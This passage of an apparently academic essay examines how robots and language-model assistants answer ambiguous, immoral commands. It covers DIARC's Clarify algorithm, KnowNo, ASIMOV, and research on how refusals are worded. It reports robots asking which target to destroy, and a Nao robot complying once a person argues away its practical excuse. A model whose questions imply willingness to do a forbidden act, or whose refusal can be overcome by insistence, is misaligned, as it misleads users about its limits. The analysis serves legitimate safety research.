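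Jackson and Williams also imagine a third vase that the person wants and the robot cannot see. They don't consider this "overly problematic," because getting the plastic vase is permissible and the robot would have got it anyway if it had known of no other. This is true, but in their example the robot did know of another. If both vases had been acceptable, it would have asked which one the person wanted, and the answer might have revealed the third. The robot didn't ask because it had ruled out the fragile vase, but the person still had a reason to want a vase other than the plastic one.

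The robot could instead ask, "Do you want me to get the plastic vase?", explain why it can't get the fragile one, and wait for confirmation. This question is honest because the robot would get the plastic vase if the person said yes. Jackson and Williams decided against this approach because it would slow down and burden people who probably meant the permissible vase. But they say it may be the better choice where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences.

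The earlier example of the cups suggests that confirmation is often worth the time. If asking takes five seconds and a wrong trip wastes a minute, asking saves time whenever the chance of a wrong trip is above one in twelve. The chance is far higher than that for a visitor who doesn't know the rule about the vase, and probably lower for a colleague who does. Stating the assumption aloud is a compromise between asking and acting without asking. The person can object, but they have to interrupt a robot that is already moving.

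Apart from its effect on clarifying questions, considering every interpretation can prevent unnecessary refusals. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a newer system that deliberately links ambiguous phrases to objects before judging safety. If told to get the vase, such a system could choose the fragile one and then refuse, even though the person would have been happy with the plastic one. Clarify finds the acceptable interpretation because it considers both vases before choosing one.

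### Commands with too many interpretations

Clarify simulates complete interpretations, so the number of simulations is the product of the number of candidates for each vague phrase. Jackson and Williams give the example "Take the thing to the place." Ten possible things and ten possible places would require 100 simulations, and a third phrase with ten candidates would raise that to 1,000. They warn that this may take too much computing, and that a question naming every interpretation would be unacceptably long.

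The length of the robot's reply would probably become a problem sooner than the computing would. Its refusal to destroy either of two notebooks is 27 words long, and each further notebook would add 13. At 150 words a minute, a refusal covering ten notebooks would be 131 words long and take nearly a minute to say. One covering a hundred would take almost nine minutes.

Jackson and Williams suggest three ways for the robot to respond to very vague commands. The simplest is a general request such as "I do not know what you mean. Can you be more specific?" This is easy to build, but the person presumably thought the order was already clear, and the reply doesn't help them see what was wrong with it.

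The robot could instead mention two or three of the most likely interpretations and leave the question open. It might ask, "Should I take the mug to the kitchen or the ball to the bedroom, or did you mean something else?" The software would have to simulate only those interpretations.

The last suggestion is for the robot to say which phrases it doesn't understand, such as "the thing" and "the place". This requires no simulation and doesn't favour any interpretation. Jackson and Williams note that some systems already do this, citing Tellex and colleagues. They propose a combined system that would use Clarify when there are only a few candidates and this less precise question when there are more.

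The combined system could bring back the original problem. Suppose a robot that may not destroy anything is in a storeroom with fifty boxes, and a person says, "Destroy the box." There are too many candidates for Clarify, so the robot says that it doesn't know what "the box" means, which sounds as if it would go ahead once it knew. The same robot would have refused if there had been three boxes. The general request is somewhat safer, because a listener may suppose that the robot didn't catch the word "destroy." Under an absolute rule, the open question is also flawed, because "something else" suggests that the robot would accept some other act of destruction, even if it checks the interpretations it mentions.

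A check that needs less computation could prevent this. Since the rule against destroying things applies to every target, the software could reject destroy(X) after one simulation instead of fifty. It would then need to simulate individual candidates only for rules that apply to some targets, like the one about the fragile vase. If there were still too many candidates, it could simulate a sample, though a sample can't show that all the rest are permissible. Jackson and Williams don't propose such a check, but it fits their principle that moral reasoning should come before the clarifying question.

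The method also doesn't robustly handle the opposite case, in which a phrase has no plausible referent at all. For many such cases, Jackson and Williams think that deciding what the robot ought to do is harder than programming it to do so, and that the decision will take studies with people.

### Mishearing and indirect requests

Clarify can examine only the interpretations it receives, so it can't recover one that an earlier step has discarded. Jackson and Williams mention the words "brake" and "break." Suppose a person and a robot are pushing a loaded trolley down a ramp, and the person says, "Brake the trolley!" If the speech recognizer outputs "break," and there is only one trolley, the command has only one interpretation, so Clarify never runs. The robot refuses to damage the trolley, and the trolley keeps rolling.

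Jackson and Williams say their method would handle such cases automatically if the recognizer passed on several plausible guesses instead of only its best one. Clarify would then receive both the "brake" and "break" interpretations, reject the second, and have the robot brake.

This would work well for the trolley but would make assuming good faith riskier, because Clarify counts the acceptable interpretations without weighting them by likelihood. If the recognizer assigned a 95 percent probability to "break" and kept "brake" as an alternative, the robot would still announce that it assumed the person meant braking. A person who had ordered it to break something would hear no objection unless the robot also explained what it had ruled out, as it did with the vase. The extra guesses would also require more computation. Three guesses about the words and two about the speaker's intention would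 turn 100 interpretations into as many as 600.

An indirect request can be ambiguous even when the robot hears every word correctly. "Can you punch Shaun?" might be a question about the robot's abilities or an order phrased like "Can you pass the salt?" Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot may do best to assume the unproblematic meaning. But the obvious answer to a question about ability is "Yes, I can," and a person who meant the words as an order would take that as agreement. To avoid implying willingness, the robot would have to add that it won't punch Shaun, so it needs to account for a possible order even after deciding that the person was only asking about its abilities.

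Jackson and Williams don't claim that these other kinds of ambiguity do the same harm. They write that researchers would first have to show that each kind has morally relevant consequences and that existing dialogue systems handle those consequences badly.

### Norms that depend on the speaker and the place

The result of the check also depends on the robot's rules. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Suppose the robot had used Clarify, with a stack of planks in the yard and no rule about other people's property. Both the planks and the fence boards would have passed the simulation, and the robot might have asked whether the contractor wanted a plank from the stack or one from the fence. That question would correctly imply that the robot was willing to take the fence apart.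 Clarify makes the robot's questions consistent with its rules, so a robot with bad rules will ask questions that reveal them.

The check does not depend on who is speaking either. Clarify receives the speaker as an input but uses it only to compose the robot's replies (lines 23 and 26), and the simulation receives only the interpretation. Yet one of the five conditions that Briggs and colleagues set for accepting an order is that the robot's role obliges it to obey. They describe a robot that follows a stranger down the street merely because the stranger said, "Please follow me." If the stranger had instead asked a robot running Clarify to carry "the bag" and there were two, the robot would have found both bags acceptable and asked which one.

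Whether an action is wrong also depends on context. It is wrong to hit a person but not a baseball, and to speak loudly in a library but not outside. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Goal Manager originally treated a forbidden action as forbidden in every context. It also tended to choose whatever action it could take immediately, so it could start on an order before detecting that a later step would break a norm. A robot that asks clarifying questions could therefore ask about an interpretation, get an answer, and begin acting before it found the problem and stopped.

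To fix both problems, they connected DIARC to a task planner, which works out a whole sequence of actions in advance, and to software that recognizes places from laser scans. Each norm forbids, permits or requires an action or state x in a context C. The planner turns a prohibition into the condition that C and x must not both be true at any step of the plan. An obligation becomes the condition that x must be true at every step where C is true. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies all these conditions.

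The researchers tested the system with an order to report the occupants of a room. The robot had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture, and then report. A norm forbade taking pictures in a washroom. The planner returned the three-step plan in a corridor, a laboratory and a study room, but returned no plan in the washroom. Checking only the order or the first step would have missed the problem, because neither was forbidden. The test was modest, since the team played back scans collected earlier, partly to avoid gatherings of students during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot planned its actions without carrying them out.

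People still have to write the norms in advance, and the details of a norm's wording can rule out harmless plans. Under the washroom norm, "has taken a picture" and "is in the washroom" must never both be true. If the robot were to photograph the laboratory and then enter the washroom, the first statement would normally still be true, so the planner would reject the plan even though it is harmless. This didn't arise in the test because the robot stayed in one room for each plan.

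The planner could also improve the robot's explanations. When it can't find a plan, it returns an "unsatisfiable core," a minimal set of goals, norms and conditions that can't all hold at once. In the washroom example, the core showed that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. The robot could then say that it may not take pictures in washrooms, which is more accurate than saying that reporting occupants or taking pictures is forbidden. Jackson and Williams write that adding the planner leaves Clarify largely the same except in the final steps, where it words a refusal. Jackson and colleagues left turning the core into a spoken refusal for future work.

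## What the robot should say instead

Clarify stops the robot from asking which cash box to steal, but the refusal it produces instead does little more than state a rule. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams acknowledge that such refusals may offend people and that the wording needs more study. A good reply should make clear that the robot won't comply, preferably without annoying someone who meant no harm.

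### What each reply implies

We can judge a reply by asking what kind of robot would have a reason to say it, the same test that Grice's account suggested for questions. We apply this test to five replies in the table. The confirmation question comes from Jackson and Williams, the three refusals from Hanson and colleagues, and the rebuke from *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019).

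| Reply | Example | What a listener may infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation question | "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" | The robot may refuse, or may act once the person says yes |
| Plain refusal | "I cannot do that." | It won't act now, for a moral or a practical reason |
| Refusal with a moral reason | "It would be wrong for me to help you break into Bob's laptop." | It won't act as long as the reason applies |
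| Refusal that pleads inability | "My arm motors are not strong enough for me to carry a backpack." | It might act if it could |
| Rebuke | "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" | It won't act, and it blames the person for asking |

A confirmation question can catch a misunderstanding, but the robot could get the same benefit by refusing first: "I won't destroy a computer. Did I mishear you?" The question asks only about what the person said, and a person who answers "No, you heard me" has already heard the refusal.

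A plain refusal leaves the reason unclear. Jackson and colleagues point out that a person who refuses on ethical grounds is often able to do what was asked but unwilling. Inability and unwillingness are harder to separate in a robot, because its programming may make it unable to act unethically. "I cannot do that" is then true, but a robot that was physically unable to do the task could say the same thing. "I won't do that" would be clearer, though none of the robots in these experiments said it.

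Giving a moral reason for refusing makes the robot's unwillingness clear if the reason is general enough to cover targets the person didn't name. A rebuke conveys much the same unwillingness but adds blame. Briggs and colleagues contrast "I would be a bad robot if I did that!" with "You're a bad person for asking me to do that!" The harshness of the second response therefore needs some other justification. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a rebuke in front of other people might do more to support a norm, but would do the robot more social harm if the onlookers disapprove. They also think it may achieve little if the robot has low standing in the group.

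### Why pleading inability sounds willing

Suppose someone asks a friend to help rob a shop on Friday, and the friend replies, "I'm busy on Friday." The obvious response is to suggest Saturday. When someone refuses a request, listeners expect to hear the most important reason, and an objection to robbery would apply on any day. By mentioning only the day, the friend implies that they don't object to the robbery itself.

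Hanson and colleagues made up a dialogue in which Alice, who has forgotten her computer, asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his password. If the robot replies only that its arm motors are too weak, she may conclude that it would help if it were stronger. She could then offer to carry the backpack herself and ask the robot to help with the password. A clarifying question such as "The left one or the right one?" implies willingness in a similar way, because it suggests that the robot needs only one more detail before it will act.

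Briggs and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a robot responds to this kind of offer. A person tells a small Nao robot on a desk to walk forward, and it refuses because there is "no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person says, "I will catch you," and repeats the order again, and the robot walks. This is sensible behaviour for a robot whose only objection is the risk of falling. But someone who has seen it would have good reason to treat any practical excuse as an obstacle to remove.

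A robot that checks for practical problems first can unintentionally cite inability instead of a moral reason when it refuses an unethical order. In Briggs and colleagues' procedure, the robot looks for a way to carry out an order before it considers whether the order is permissible. If it finds none, it replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." A robot that had never learned to make tea would therefore give this reply to an order to poison someone's tea. Clarify could make the same mistake, because it also has to find an action before it can run the moral check. Jackson and colleagues recommend giving the moral reason even when inability is the more immediate one, so that the robot doesn't seem to condone the request.

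Giving only the moral reason can also mislead. Hanson and colleagues note that Alice might then think the robot was strong enough to carry the backpack. Giving both reasons avoids this, but it makes the reply longer and may make the wrong seem less serious.

Hanson and colleagues tested how people prefer a robot to refuse an order that is both wrong and difficult. They showed 97 people videos in which a person tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants knew beforehand that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine possible orders and, after each, watched four replies and chose their favorite. All four replies began "I cannot do that." One gave no reason, and the others added a moral reason, a practical reason, or both.

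Of the 291 choices, 132 were for the moral reason alone, 126 for both the moral reason and inability, 13 for inability alone and 20 for no reason. People wanted the moral reason in 89 percent of cases but were almost evenly split on whether the robot should also mention inability. Their preferences hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement. Even when the robot was supposed to throw the cup, which it had almost no chance of doing accurately, only 5 of the 97 choices were for inability alone.

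The practical reason may have been less popular because it was odd. The robot gave the probability that it would fail to get the cup onto Gabby, which was only 10 percent for pushing, and a 90 percent chance of success is a weak reason to refuse. But some participants objected to the principle as well as the wording. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it threw liquid on people.

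Participants who preferred both reasons often wanted to know what the robot could do. One pointed out that a user might later ask it to throw something away. Others thought mentioning the robot's inability would discourage the person from asking again, though Alice's offer to carry the backpack shows how this could fail. A robot could give both facts and prevent that misunderstanding by saying, "I wouldn't do that even if I could." None of the replies in the experiment connected the two reasons this way.

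These results fit the argument about implied willingness but don't test it. Hanson and colleagues asked people which reply they preferred, not whether they thought the robot would have thrown the coffee if its aim had been better.

### Too harsh and too mild

A refusal can be clear about the robot's willingness and still be needlessly unpleasant. Linguists who study politeness use "face" to mean the public image that people want to protect. It includes their wish for others to approve of what they want and their wish to act without interference. A moral refusal threatens the wish for approval by expressing disapproval of the request. Jackson and colleagues proposed that the threat to face should be proportional to how wrong the request is. If a robot refuses a flagrantly immoral order too politely, they argue, it may seem to approve of the act even though it won't take part.

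To test this, they showed 58 people videos in which Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet has any money in it. Pepper replies with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke like the one in the table. Everyone saw all four combinations of request and reply, in an order balanced across participants, and rated each on scales from 0 to 100, with 50 as the ideal on the harshness scale.

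| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hint about the game | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (88,850) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The figures in brackets are Bayes factors for the verdict beside them. The pattern matches what Jackson and colleagues predicted, but three of the four factors are only weak evidence. Only the rebuke for requesting a hint was clearly out of proportion. It was also the only reply that clearly made people like the robot less than they had before the requests, with a Bayes factor of 96. Participants found the mild question about the wallet too polite, rating it 66.6 on a scale where 50 was ideal, but they had already rated Pepper about 60 when it had only taught a game.

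Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should err on the side of mildness, at least if its designers care how much people like it. The advice seems less important for the orders in the clarification experiments. The robot lost goodwill when it scolded someone over a board game, but not when it scolded someone who wanted to go through another person's wallet, which is closer to stealing a cash box.

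The study also provides some evidence against the worry that mildness suggests approval. After each exchange, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to comply. If the mild question had suggested approval, they should have rated looking in the wallet as more permissible after the question than after the rebuke. But the data were about five times more probable if only the request mattered than if the robot's reply mattered too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is because neither reply implied a willingness to comply. That is plausible, and it would mean that a robot can be polite as long as it doesn't sound willing. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they had no which-one question for comparison. Participants also rated each request twice, and may have wanted their two answers to agree.

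### Direct refusals and hints

The rebuke was harsher than the mild question, but it was also more direct, because it stated its objection while the question left the person to work it out. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) separated directness from harshness by testing four replies, two direct and two indirect, on 31 people from a university community. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment online with 200 people.

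In the scenario, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with the help of a Furhat, a robot with an animated face. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes an improper request. Depending on the video, Riley asks the robot to give out the code that Sam needs to collect payment, take five minutes off the pair's recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or help with a harmless prank. Each online participant watched four short videos and saw every request and every reply once. The table gives the average ratings from the 2026 study on scales from 1 to 7. For harshness, 1 is extremely polite and 7 is extremely harsh.

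| Reply | Wording | Effective | Appropriate | Harsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.83 |
| Direct, formal | An apology and a reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.25 |
| Indirect, familiar | "Hey friend," followed by "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.18 |
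| Indirect, vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.13 |

People rated both direct replies as more effective and more appropriate than either indirect one. The Bayes factors for these comparisons ranged from 14 to several billion, and the largest gaps were about one point. The ratings don't explain why people preferred the direct replies, but one of the only five people who commented on the robot's choice of language complained that it hadn't answered the request: "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" A listener who can't tell whether the robot has refused may well think it is still willing.

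This is a reason to be wary of using a confirmation question to hint at a refusal, which the person then has to infer. The familiar reply, which also used a question to convey disapproval, did worse than the direct ones. The comparison is imperfect because that reply was also chummy and sarcastic, and people may have disliked those qualities more than the question. The vague reply contained no question but did no better than the familiar one, and it also failed to give the person a clear answer.

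The most useful finding for designers concerns the formal reply, which people found about as effective as the blunt one but more appropriate and much more polite. A robot can therefore be direct without being harsh, an option that the 2019 study didn't include. The formal reply doesn't contain the word "no" either, but it states a rule that applies to the request. For the two computers, a similar reply might be "I'm sorry, but I won't destroy either of them. We don't damage lab equipment." This makes clear that the robot will refuse whichever computer the person meant, and the rule extends the refusal to the other equipment in the room.

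Mott and colleagues recommend that robots use the blunt reply for wrongs with material consequences, such as tampering with someone's pay, and the formal one for social wrongs, such as insulting a colleague. They call this policy "bounded proportionality" because the robot adjusts its harshness but always stays direct. Their evidence for staying direct is much better than their evidence for adjusting harshness. In the smaller 2024 study, the best reply depended on the request. In the replication, the data were about eight times more probable if the relative effectiveness of the replies did not depend on the request, and the result for appropriateness was inconclusive. People also rated the formal reply as the most appropriate of the four, even though they thought it matched the seriousness of the request least well. On this evidence, a robot that always used the formal reply would do nearly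 as well as one that adjusted its harshness.

### Preferences, beliefs and norms

The reply people prefer isn't necessarily the one that best protects a norm. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) followed up the Battleship experiment in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*. According to Briggs and colleagues, the 118 participants saw robots that presented as male or female refuse requests from a man or a woman. Male participants liked the male robot more after a strong refusal, but liked the female robot less. A designer who wanted only to maximize liking would build this prejudice into the machine by making female-voiced robots refuse more gently.

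The politeness studies did collect some ratings close to the norm. The 2019 study measured permissibility, as described above. In the replication, Mott and colleagues asked people after each video how wrong Riley's request was, mainly to check that the four requests differed in seriousness. The average was 5.24 after the blunt reply and 4.97 after the vague one, and the data were about 17 times more probable if the reply made no difference than if it did. Hanson and colleagues also asked how wrong each order was, but before participants saw the replies, so those ratings can't show any effect of the robot's reply.

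Both studies that could have detected an effect of wording on people's moral judgement found evidence against one. But every reply in the studies of wording expressed some disapproval, and none asked for a missing detail, so the results don't show that a robot's reply has no effect. They suggest that how a robot objects makes little difference to the norm, so designers can choose a reply that is clear and polite. Of the studies discussed here, only the cash-box experiment compared a refusal with a which-one question.

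There is also some evidence that refusals affect what people do. In an experiment described by Briggs and colleagues, people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one that it had just finished building. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, showed signs of distress if they insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower before the others responded to the protest by sending the robot to a different one, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing. But a hidden operator controlled the robot, and the experiment didn't compare a moral reason with a practical one or a direct refusal with a hint. People may have felt sorry for the robot without thinking it was wrong to knock over the tower.

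None of these experiments compared a confirmation question with a refusal. The mild question in the 2019 study came closest, but it asked whether the student should be making the request, not whether the student really wanted the robot to comply. Answering yes to the mild question defends the request, whereas a person who answers yes to a confirmation question has repeated the order and may expect the robot to obey. Researchers could test the difference by adding a third video to the cash-box experiment in which Pepper asks, "Do you really want me to steal a cash box?" They should also ask viewers what they think Pepper will do if the person says yes.

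## Robots and assistants built on language models

DIARC asked about the notebooks before checking its rules because its designers had put the two steps in separate components that ran in that order. A robot built on a large language model may not have separate components for these steps. A single model can read the command "Destroy the notebook," judge it and write the reply. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the command and the tokens it has already written. Any judgement it makes is part of this prediction, not a separate step, and affects only which words become likely.

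This removes the cause of the problem in DIARC, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal. Developers presumably train such a model both to ask when an order is vague and to refuse when an order is wrong. "Destroy the notebook" is both, and whether the model asks or refuses may depend on how bad the act sounds. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explains that some models write hidden reasoning before they answer. A model could use this reasoning to work out that it would refuse whatever the user's clarification, but it may not. To find the problem in a language model, someone has to try many orders and look at the replies, whereas a programmer could read DIARC's code and see that the moral check came too late.

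### How a language-model robot decides to ask

Engineers can also put a language model inside a fixed sequence of steps, and then the order of the steps matters again. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built an early system of this kind, KnowNo, which works as follows:

1. The language model receives the order, a list of the objects in view and a few worked examples, and writes four candidate actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here."
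2. The software asks the model which option is correct and uses the probability of each letter, A to E, as that option's score.
3. It keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂, where q̂ is a number fixed in advance.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The letters are there because a model gives long sentences a lower probability than short ones merely for having more tokens.

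To find q̂, the designers collect example orders and record what the person wanted. For each example, they subtract the score of the correct option from 1, so a large result means the model did badly. They sort the N results from smallest to largest, and q̂ is the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and often a failure rate of 15 percent, which gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, or the 341st result.

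Suppose that result is 0.75. The correct option then scored at least 0.25 in at least 341 of the 400 examples, so the robot keeps options that score 0.25 or more. If new orders resemble the examples, the kept options will include the correct one at least 85 percent of the time on average, however poor the model's scores are. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, which can leave the robot with more options, to be 99 percent sure that the guarantee held for their particular examples.) This technique is called conformal prediction.

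The table applies the threshold of 0.25 to the notebooks and the mug, with invented scores.

| Order | Scores | Options kept | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Get the notebook" | Green 0.47, red 0.43, all others 0.10 | Green, red | Asks which one |
| "Destroy the notebook" | Green 0.47, red 0.43, all others 0.10 | Green, red | Asks which one |
| "Destroy the mug" | Mug 0.91, all others 0.09 | Mug | Destroys the mug |

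The first two rows are identical because the scores measure what the person probably meant, which is equally unclear in both. The rule does not depend on whether the act is permissible. The result in the third row is worse than anything DIARC did, since DIARC refused to destroy the mug.

A model with safety training might avoid this by declining to list destructive actions, or by giving the fifth option a high score. But in KnowNo the fifth option means that the person wants some other action and then has to supply it. The kitchen prompt that Ren and colleagues print contains four worked examples, about drinks, snacks and a can to throw away, and none includes a refusal. When the robot asks for help, the person either picks an option or halts the robot, but the robot itself never declines.

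Ren and colleagues did consider safety. In their opening example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The researchers want the robot to ask which bowl instead of guessing and perhaps starting a fire. One of the options is dangerous, but the question doesn't mislead the listener, because a robot that followed only the four steps would put the metal bowl in the microwave if the person chose it. The same is true of the notebooks. The question becomes misleading once designers add a safety check that covers only the robot's actions, because the robot will then ask about acts it would refuse to carry out, which is how DIARC came to have the problem.

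Requiring more reliability can make this problem worse. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal one 0.12. With a threshold of 0.25, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. If the designers want the right action 99 percent of the time, the threshold might fall to 0.05, and the robot would offer the metal bowl as an alternative even though the model rated it unlikely.

Asking helped the robot do what people wanted. Ren and colleagues tested it in an office kitchen on seven kinds of order, one of which was potentially unsafe. The robot settled on a right plan 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when it never asked, and it asked for help in 67 percent of cases. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose scores were less reliable, the success rate was still 87 percent, but the robot had to ask in 86 percent of cases. A robot that asks this often will sooner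 or later ask about something it shouldn't do.

### Adding a moral check

A designer could try to fix KnowNo by adding "refuse" to the options and including forbidden orders among the calibration examples, with refusal as the correct answer. The 85 percent guarantee that the correct option is among those kept would then cover refusals too, but the robot could still keep forbidden options alongside them. If refusing scored 0.50 and destroying the green notebook scored 0.30, the robot would keep both and ask whether to destroy the notebook or refuse.

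A safer design would remove forbidden candidates before scoring the rest and refuse if none remained, much as the 2022 algorithm does in DIARC. The filter could be a second call to the same language model to check whether each candidate action is acceptable. It would only be as good as the model's judgement, which most recent safety tests for robots examine.

### What newer tests measure

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large collection of safety questions about images and written scenarios, which Google DeepMind uses to test the models behind its robots. Some of the scenarios come from reports of real injuries. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores models by how often their answers, safe or unsafe, match human judgement. ASIMOV-2.0 adds generated videos and tasks with physical constraints.

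The older DIARC robot would have answered this type of question about the notebooks correctly, yet it still asked which one to destroy. A high score therefore suggests that a model could do the filtering, but doesn't show that a robot uses this ability before it speaks.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including respectful dialogue, "thinking about safety before acting" and lower-level systems that prevent collisions. For dialogue, the robot relies on the underlying Gemini model's policies against content such as hate speech, sexually explicit material and personal information. A clarifying question such as "Should I destroy the left one or the right one?" contains none of these and isn't a physical action, so both the dialogue policies and the safeguards on physical action could miss it. Gemini may well refuse such an order anyway because of its general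 training, but this would have to be tested on the robot.

The ASIMOV paper also studies robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that a model receives along with its task. The researchers generated some of these automatically and developed ways of amending them to agree better with human judgement. A constitution could include a rule about speech, such as "If you would refuse every reading of an order, don't ask which one the person meant." DIARC needed a new algorithm to achieve this, whereas a language model could be given the rule in one sentence, though without DIARC's assurance that the robot would always comply. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the paper's starting point, would not be enough, because they forbid a robot to harm people but don't forbid it to ask whom to harm.

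*AmbiK* (2025) is a collection of written kitchen tasks for testing how well a system detects and resolves ambiguity. The tasks come in nearly identical pairs. Someone with ordinary knowledge could carry out one task in each pair without asking anything, while the other is ambiguous and comes with a clarifying question and its answer. Language models drafted the tasks and people checked them. Judged only on detecting and resolving ambiguity, a system that asked which notebook to destroy would succeed, because the order is ambiguous.

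Neither kind of measure counts it as a failure when a robot responds to a forbidden request by asking which one the person means. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts don't cover the robot's questions, and such a question does well on ambiguity detection. KnowNo's success rate doesn't penalize it. A test that did penalize it would need to vary together whether the act is permissible and whether the request is ambiguous, as the DIARC demonstration did on a small scale.

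| | One possible target | Two possible targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissible act | "Get the mug": do it | "Get the notebook": ask which one |
| Forbidden act | "Destroy the mug": refuse | "Destroy the notebook": refuse |

A system has the problem if it responds correctly to the first three orders but asks a question in response to the fourth. The test should cover many acts of varying seriousness, since a model might refuse at once to punch a student but ask which computer to knock over. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* mentions automated red-teaming, in which software continually searches for inputs that make the robot fail. Such a search could also find these cases if its designers counted them as failures.

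### What developers ask of chat assistants

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec treats misunderstandings and harmful instructions as separate risks. For example, a user might say "clean up my desktop" and the assistant might misunderstand and delete every file. OpenAI's remedies for such mistakes include asking clarifying questions. For certain harmful instructions, the remedy is to refuse or to give a "safe completion," a reply that helps only as much as is safe.

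An order to destroy one of two notebooks carries both risks. Two more of OpenAI's instructions apply to it. The first is that the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask questions as appropriate. If it would refuse whatever the user intended, it has no reason to ask, which is the same test drawn from Grice's account for the robot. The second is that, before responding, the assistant should collect all the instructions that might apply and discard those that conflict with higher-ranking rules. The moral check therefore comes first, but the assistant uses it to discard whole instructions, not to compare different readings of one instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

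OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to this comparison, the assistant should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives when needed.

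Responding to every reading of an ambiguous request is much easier in text than with a robot arm. An assistant asked for the capital of Georgia can name both Tbilisi and Atlanta. If one reading is harmless and another is harmful, it can help with the first and decline the second in the same reply, as the DIARC robot did with the two vases.

OpenAI's example of checking with the user is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The assistant can point this out, but the user decides. "Do you really want to send this?" is therefore an honest confirmation question, because the assistant will send the email if the user says yes. But the more often an assistant asks such questions about permissible acts, the more misleading it is to ask "Do you really want me to delete the audit records?" when it intends to refuse.

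*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It instructs Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that when Claude declines a request, it should be open about not helping but doesn't have to give its reasons.

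If Claude was certain to refuse a request, asking which target the user meant would be hard to reconcile with that openness, since the question would suggest that it was going to help. The freedom to withhold reasons is more of a problem. People who hear only that Claude won't help with one target can't tell whether it would help with another. Claude can have good reason not to explain, for example when the explanation would itself be harmful, but it can still say "I won't do that for any of them", which makes clear that the refusal covers every target without revealing why.

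### When a purpose question is worth asking

For a robot with an absolute rule, asking why someone wants a computer destroyed is as misleading as asking which one. Chat assistants, however, receive many requests that are acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another. Suppose someone asks how to see the messages on their daughter's phone. They might be setting up a first phone for a seven-year-old, or they might want to spy on an adult. Always refusing would let down the young child's parent, while always helping would wrong the adult daughter. The assistant can distinguish the two cases by asking, "How old is she, and what are you worried about?"

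Suppose 1,000 people send this request, of whom 950 have young children and 50 want to spy on an adult. If the assistant refuses everyone, it turns away 950 parents for no good reason. If it helps everyone, it assists 50 spies. If it asks a clarifying question, and half of the spies answer truthfully while the other half lie, it helps all 950 parents and 25 spies, and each parent has to type one more message. That seems better than either blanket policy if the possible harm is moderate. If the 25 were trying to build a weapon, the harm would be too great, and the assistant should refuse without asking.

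The question about the daughter implies that the assistant is willing to help, at least given a suitable answer, and unlike in the case of the notebooks, the implication is true. The user can also see from the wording what the decision depends on, so the question might even draw attention to the norm that adults have a right to private messages. This guess would be easy to test by asking people to rate such spying after they had read the exchange.

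OpenAI's ranking of rules gives some guidance on when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. Nobody in a conversation can override the highest, root-level rules, whereas context can override the lowest, called guidelines. A question makes sense if only a guideline stands in the way of a request, because the user's purpose may well change the outcome. It is pointless if a root-level rule forbids the act for any purpose. But purpose can also determine whether a high-ranking rule applies, so the test is whether some plausible answer would lead the assistant to help, not the rule's rank alone.

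### Assistants without a body

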